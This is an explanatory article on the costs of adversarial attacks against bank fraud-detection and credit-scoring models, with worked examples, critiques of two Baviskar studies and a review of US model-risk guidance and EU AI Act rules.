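*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) makes the easy mistake of inverting the fraction, putting the cost of a false negative in the numerator. With that formula, this bank would flag only payments with a fraud probability above 93.75%. The mistake doesn't necessarily affect the study's results, because its software finds the lowest-cost threshold by trying many.

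The threshold also depends on the amount. With c at $10, the rule gives:

| Amount of the payment | Flag if the fraud probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $20 | 33% |
| $150 | 6.3% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 0.1% |

A fraudster can exploit this by splitting a theft. A single $1,000 transfer triggers an alert at a fraud probability of 1%, but each of ten $100 transfers triggers one only above 9.1%. The bank can reduce this weakness by setting A to the amount the thief could still take from the account if the payment went unnoticed, rather than the amount of the payment itself.

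The rule works only if p is close to the true probability. If an attacker alters a fraudulent payment so that its score drops from 40% to 3%, the bank will let it through even though it is just as likely to be fraud. In Baviskar's tests on credit data, an attack increased the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points. A threshold that minimized costs may no longer do so after such an attack.

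### Measuring a model by the money it saves

The threshold rule is older than the research on attacks. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, cites a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan for the rule's foundations. In the documentation's example, which uses German loan applications, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. This gives a threshold of 1/6 (16.7%), close to the 19% that Cartella and colleagues used in their attacks on German loan data.

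In *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (2013), Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues proposed comparing card-fraud models by the money they gain and lose. They also presented a method that chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. On real payments from a large European card processor, they measured cost improvements of up to 23% over existing methods.

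The savings measure comes from the same line of research. It compares a model's cost with the cheaper of two policies that need no model, which are to flag every payment or to flag none:

savings = (cost without a model − cost with the model) / cost without a model

A perfect model scores 100%, a model that costs as much as using no model scores 0%, and one that costs more has a negative score.

Developers can also train a model to give more weight to expensive mistakes. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten built a decision tree that uses the cost of each individual error to choose its branches. It did better than other cost-sensitive methods on data from card fraud, credit scoring and direct marketing. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020) presents two more methods that directly optimize the bank's financial objective. These methods do not make a model harder to evade. A model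 that puts the most weight on large payments may even give an attacker a reason to keep each payment small.

### The invented bank under attack

The bank processes a million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Without a model, its cheaper policy is to flag no payments and lose 2,000 × $150 = $300,000, because flagging every payment would cost almost $10 million in false alarms.

In normal conditions the model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments. The bank loses $60,000 to the 400 frauds it misses and spends $49,900 on false alarms, for a total of $109,900.

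Suppose an attack then cuts the catch rate to 50%. The bank can keep its threshold or tighten it until the model again catches 80% of frauds. The tighter threshold would wrongly flag 2% of honest payments.

| Situation | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Accuracy | Cost | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | 4,990 | 99.5% | $109,900 | 63% |
| Attack, same threshold | 1,000 | 4,990 | 99.4% | $199,900 | 33% |
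| Attack, tighter threshold | 400 | 19,960 | 98.0% | $259,600 | 13% |

The attack raises the bank's costs by 82% but reduces the model's accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. Recall is also misleading, because it is 80% in both the first and last rows. A bank that tracked only recall would conclude that the tighter threshold had undone the damage, but the threshold added another $59,700 to the cost.

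Tightening costs more than it saves because only 600 of the 15,570 additional alerts (3.9%) are real frauds, below the 6.25% minimum under the threshold rule.

Tightening saves 600 × $150 = $90,000 in fraud but adds 14,970 false alarms. The two policies therefore cost the same when the cost of a false alarm, c, is $90,000 / 14,970, or about $6.01, and tightening is cheaper when c is lower.

| Cost of a false alarm | Same threshold | Tighter threshold | Cheaper policy |
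|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $159,980 | $99,920 | Tighter |
| $5 | $174,950 | $159,800 | Tighter |
| $10 | $199,900 | $259,600 | Same |
| $20 | $249,800 | $459,200 | Same |

If a false alarm costs more than about $12, the tighter threshold costs the bank more than having no fraud model. If the cost per false alarm stays at $10, tightening the threshold pays once the average fraud exceeds about $250.

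The bank can judge a defence in the same way. Suppose that adversarial training raises the catch rate under attack from 50% to 65%, but also raises the share of legitimate payments flagged from 0.5% to 1%. The bank saves $45,000 in fraud but spends another $49,900 on false alarms, so the defence leaves it $4,900 worse off even during an attack. Without an attack, the bank still pays for the extra false alarms and gets little in return.

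These sums assume that every false alarm costs the same. But the tighter threshold raises the number of alerts from 5,990 to 21,560, and the analysts may not keep up, as in the Pix simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues. The bank would then pay for more staff or miss some of the frauds the model flagged.

### What a false alarm costs

The answer depends on c, which banks do not know well because a customer's reaction, unlike an analyst's time, is hard to price. *False Positives in Credit Card Fraud Detection* reports that many cardholders use their card less after a bank has wrongly declined it. It also cites analysts' estimates of false positive rates between 30% and 70% in online shopping. These are presumably the share of declined payments that were honest, since no shop could refuse a third of its honest customers.

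Suppose a false alarm costs $5 in staff time, and one wrongly flagged customer in 20 moves to another bank, which loses the original bank $200 in future profit. The lost customers add an average of $10 to the cost of each false alarm, raising c from $5 to $15. A bank that counted only staff time would tighten its threshold under the attack above, expecting to save $15,150, but would lose about $134,550.

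When the same study compared models by cost, combining several models cut the cost of fraud by almost 30%. That saving may not hold under attack, since combining models did not reliably help in *FraudBench*.

A, the cost of a missed fraud, is also uncertain, because the bank does not always bear the full loss. If it refunds only half of what its customers lose, a $150 fraud costs it $75, and the rule's threshold rises from 6.25% to 11.8%. The bank then lets more fraud through, although it and the customer together still lose $150 to each fraud.

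### Expected loss on a loan

Lenders estimate how much they will lose on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is the amount the borrower owes when they stop paying, and loss given default is the share of it that the lender never recovers. If a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting on $10,000 and the lender would lose 60% of that, the expected loss is $240.

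The threshold rule also applies here. Accepting a borrower who defaults costs the lender $6,000, and refusing one who would have repaid costs it the profit on the loan, say $600. The lender should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 600/6,600, or 9.1%. As in fraud detection, the threshold should vary with the size of the loan and the profit on it. *Example Dependent Cost Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* (2014) builds these separate costs into the training of a credit model.

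Evasion lowers the lender's estimate of its losses without reducing the losses themselves. Suppose an applicant alters their application so that the model's estimate of their probability of default falls from 4% to 1%. The lender's estimated loss falls to $60, but the applicant is no more likely to repay, so the true expected loss is still $240. The lender's finances therefore look better than they are until the defaults occur.

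The best-known figure in Baviskar's study is a rise of about 5% in expected loss under attack. Baviskar trained a small neural network on an unnamed credit dataset, then used full knowledge of the model to change each input by at most 0.05 on a standardised scale. The total expected loss rose from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. The loans were the same in both cases, so only the model's predictions can have changed the total. The result therefore shows that the lender would misjudge its losses, but not that it would lose 5% more money.

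The direction of the change also shows that the attack was unrealistic. The attacker made every prediction as wrong as possible by lowering the risk scores of borrowers who would default and raising the scores of those who would repay, but no honest applicant wants to look riskier. If only the risky borrowers had altered their applications, the lender's estimate would have fallen.

The same study reports that adversarial training narrowed the gap between the model's predicted and actual default rates from 8.1 percentage points to about 3. It barely improved the model's ranking of borrowers under attack, raising the AUC from 0.658 to 0.666. For a lender that sets prices and thresholds from the predicted probabilities, the narrower gap could be worth more than the better ranking.

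### Do attacks cost more in bad times?

A second study appears to show that attacks do more damage when the economy is under stress. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), attacks reduced a credit model's AUC about twice as much in stressed periods as in calm ones. The abstract describes greater damage to economic loss too, but the study's own figures do not support this:

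| Measure | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| AUC without an attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Expected loss per loan without an attack | $157 | $162 |
| Expected loss per loan under attack | $491 | $482 |
| Increase in expected loss | $334 | $320 |

Expected loss rose slightly more in calm periods. The loss exceeded by only the worst 5% of loans hardly changed in either.

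Baviskar divided Lending Club loans made in 2014 and 2015 using the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate. Loans made when the index was below 15 counted as calm, those made when it was above 20 counted as stressed, and the study left out the rest. But the United States was not in recession in either year, and a high VIX in one week is weak evidence of whether a borrower will keep their job for the next three years. Default rates in the two test sets were almost the same, at 17.4% and 18.2%.

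An AUC of 1.0000 means that the model ranked essentially every defaulter above every borrower who repaid, which no lender can do from a loan application. Baviskar's other credit model had an AUC of 0.735, and the models in *FraudBench* were far from perfect on Lending Club loans. The inputs most likely included information recorded after the loan was made, such as how much the borrower had repaid. Baviskar attributes the score to how easily the sampled fields separate the two groups and treats it as a clean starting point. If the fields contained the outcome, the test shows how an attack affects a model that no lender could use to decide on an application.

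As in the first study, Baviskar calculated expected loss from the model's own predictions. In the calm period, the attacked model classified 40.6% of loans wrongly. Only 17.4% of borrowers defaulted, so at least 23.2% of all loans must have been good ones that the model marked as risky, even if it missed every default. Most of the apparent increase in losses probably comes from these borrowers, who would have repaid.

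The study's other main finding, that the attack raised the share of missed defaulters nearly three times as much under stress, held at one of the three thresholds tested. There, the share rose by 1.4 percentage points in calm periods and 4.1 under stress, or about 5 and 15 extra missed defaulters in test sets of 2,000 loans each. At the other two thresholds, the increases were nearly equal. Baviskar also trained a separate model for each period, with about 166,000 calm loans and 101,000 stressed ones available, so the difference in AUC may come from the models or the amount of data rather than the economy.

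A simpler reason to expect larger losses in a recession is that borrowers draw more on their credit lines before they default, and lenders recover less afterwards. Suppose the exposure in the earlier example rises from $10,000 to $11,000, and the share lost rises from 60% to 70%. Each defaulter the model misses would then cost the lender $7,700 instead of $6,000, or 28% more, even if the model is no easier to fool.

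The lender's best response would also affect honest applicants. If the profit on a good loan stays at $600, the probability of default above which the lender refuses a loan falls from 9.1% to 7.2%. Applicants between those figures would have got a loan in good times but are now refused, when they may need it most.

A better test would use only the information a lender has when deciding whether to lend. It would let risky applicants alter the fields they control, leave all other applications unchanged, and add up the real losses on the loans the model approved. Comparing 2014 with a year of high unemployment would show whether evasion costs more in bad times.

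### What the money leaves out

A total cost doesn't show which customers bear it. The invented bank's 4,990 false alarms cost $49,900 whether they affect 4,990 customers once each or 499 customers ten times each, but customers who get ten false alarms may stop using their cards. A $150 loss is also more serious for a customer with $200 in the bank than for one with $20,000.

A bank could try to include distress in c. If one false alarm in 200 blocks a payment as urgent as rent, and the bank values the harm to that customer at $1,000, the average cost of a false alarm rises by $5. But the $1,000 is a judgement about someone else's distress, and the bank has a financial interest in keeping it low. Money also cannot undo some harms. Michigan refunded people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused of fraud, but they had already spent months under suspicion.

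According to a recital in the EU's AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, credit scores determine access to housing, electricity and telecommunications as well as money, and scoring systems can perpetuate discrimination. A wrongly refused applicant might therefore miss out on a flat as well as a loan, but the lender's calculation counts only the $600 in lost profit.

The formula bases cost on the amount stolen, so a $150 theft has the same cost whether the thief buys shoes or passes the money to a group that uses it to defraud more people. Some of that group's victims may be customers of other banks, and this bank has no financial reason to count their losses. The gap between the calculated cost and the actual harm is widest in sanctions screening, where even a small payment to an armed group could do great damage.

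### American guidance on model risk

On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, supersedes a 2011 letter and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

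The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models. Under it, banks should weigh a model's complexity and the uncertainty of its assumptions and data against its importance to the business. A fraud model that screens every card payment would deserve more scrutiny than one that checks a minor product, even if both had the same error rate. This approach comes closer to measuring severity than a single accuracy score does. But because the definition covers only financial consequences, a bank could follow it closely and still give little weight to wrongly refusing a customer when the refusal costs the bank nothing.

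Several of the recommended practices could help reveal brittle models. Independent experts should challenge a model's design, and staff should compare its predictions with what later happened. Banks should also look for weaknesses that could affect several models at once, such as shared data, which may also make transfer attacks easier. But the sections on testing and validation do not mention adversarial attacks, and comparing predictions with outcomes misses some errors. An unreported fraud looks like a correct decision, and a refused applicant never gets the chance to show they would have repaid.

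The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

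The guidance also excludes software that only follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. It would therefore cover a bank's fraud model but not a rule that blocks every payment above a certain amount, although both can stop an honest customer from paying.

### Credit scoring and fraud detection under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

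The classification matters for brittle models because high-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks developers should guard against. This requirement will apply to credit-scoring models but not to models that only detect fraud, at least under this part of the Act.

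The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain where the line falls:

| System | High-risk under the credit-scoring rule? |
|---|---|
| Scores people for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Scores companies from their own accounts | No |
| Mainly detects fraud, such as forged income statements | No, even if its output feeds into a credit decision |
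| Detects money laundering only | No |
| Detects money laundering and also assesses creditworthiness | Yes |

A credit-scoring system does not leave the high-risk class just because a person makes the final decision. This fits the evidence from Michigan, where investigators were involved but many wrong findings remained.

The exception for fraud detection leaves a gap in the robustness requirement. Suppose a lender uses one model to score applicants and another to detect forged documents. If the second marks a genuine payslip as a forgery, the applicant may lose the loan, just as they might after a bad score. Yet only the scoring model has to be robust against adversarial examples. Lawmakers have a reason to make fraud detection easier, since delays and extra costs could help fraudsters, but the exception depends on the system's purpose rather than on how badly its errors can hurt someone.

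Under a separate rule, the Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. A European counterpart of MiDAS could therefore be covered, though a system of fixed rules might not count as AI.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Lawmakers said they delayed it partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

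Credit models already in use by that date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Critics quoted in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) call the exemption for existing systems a loophole that encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the robustness requirement. Lenders often retrain their models on new data, and it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change.

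The Commission's explanation of the fraud exception is a draft and could also change. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) reports that the Commission presented it in May 2026 with no formal timetable for adopting it, and that even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how far the exception reaches.
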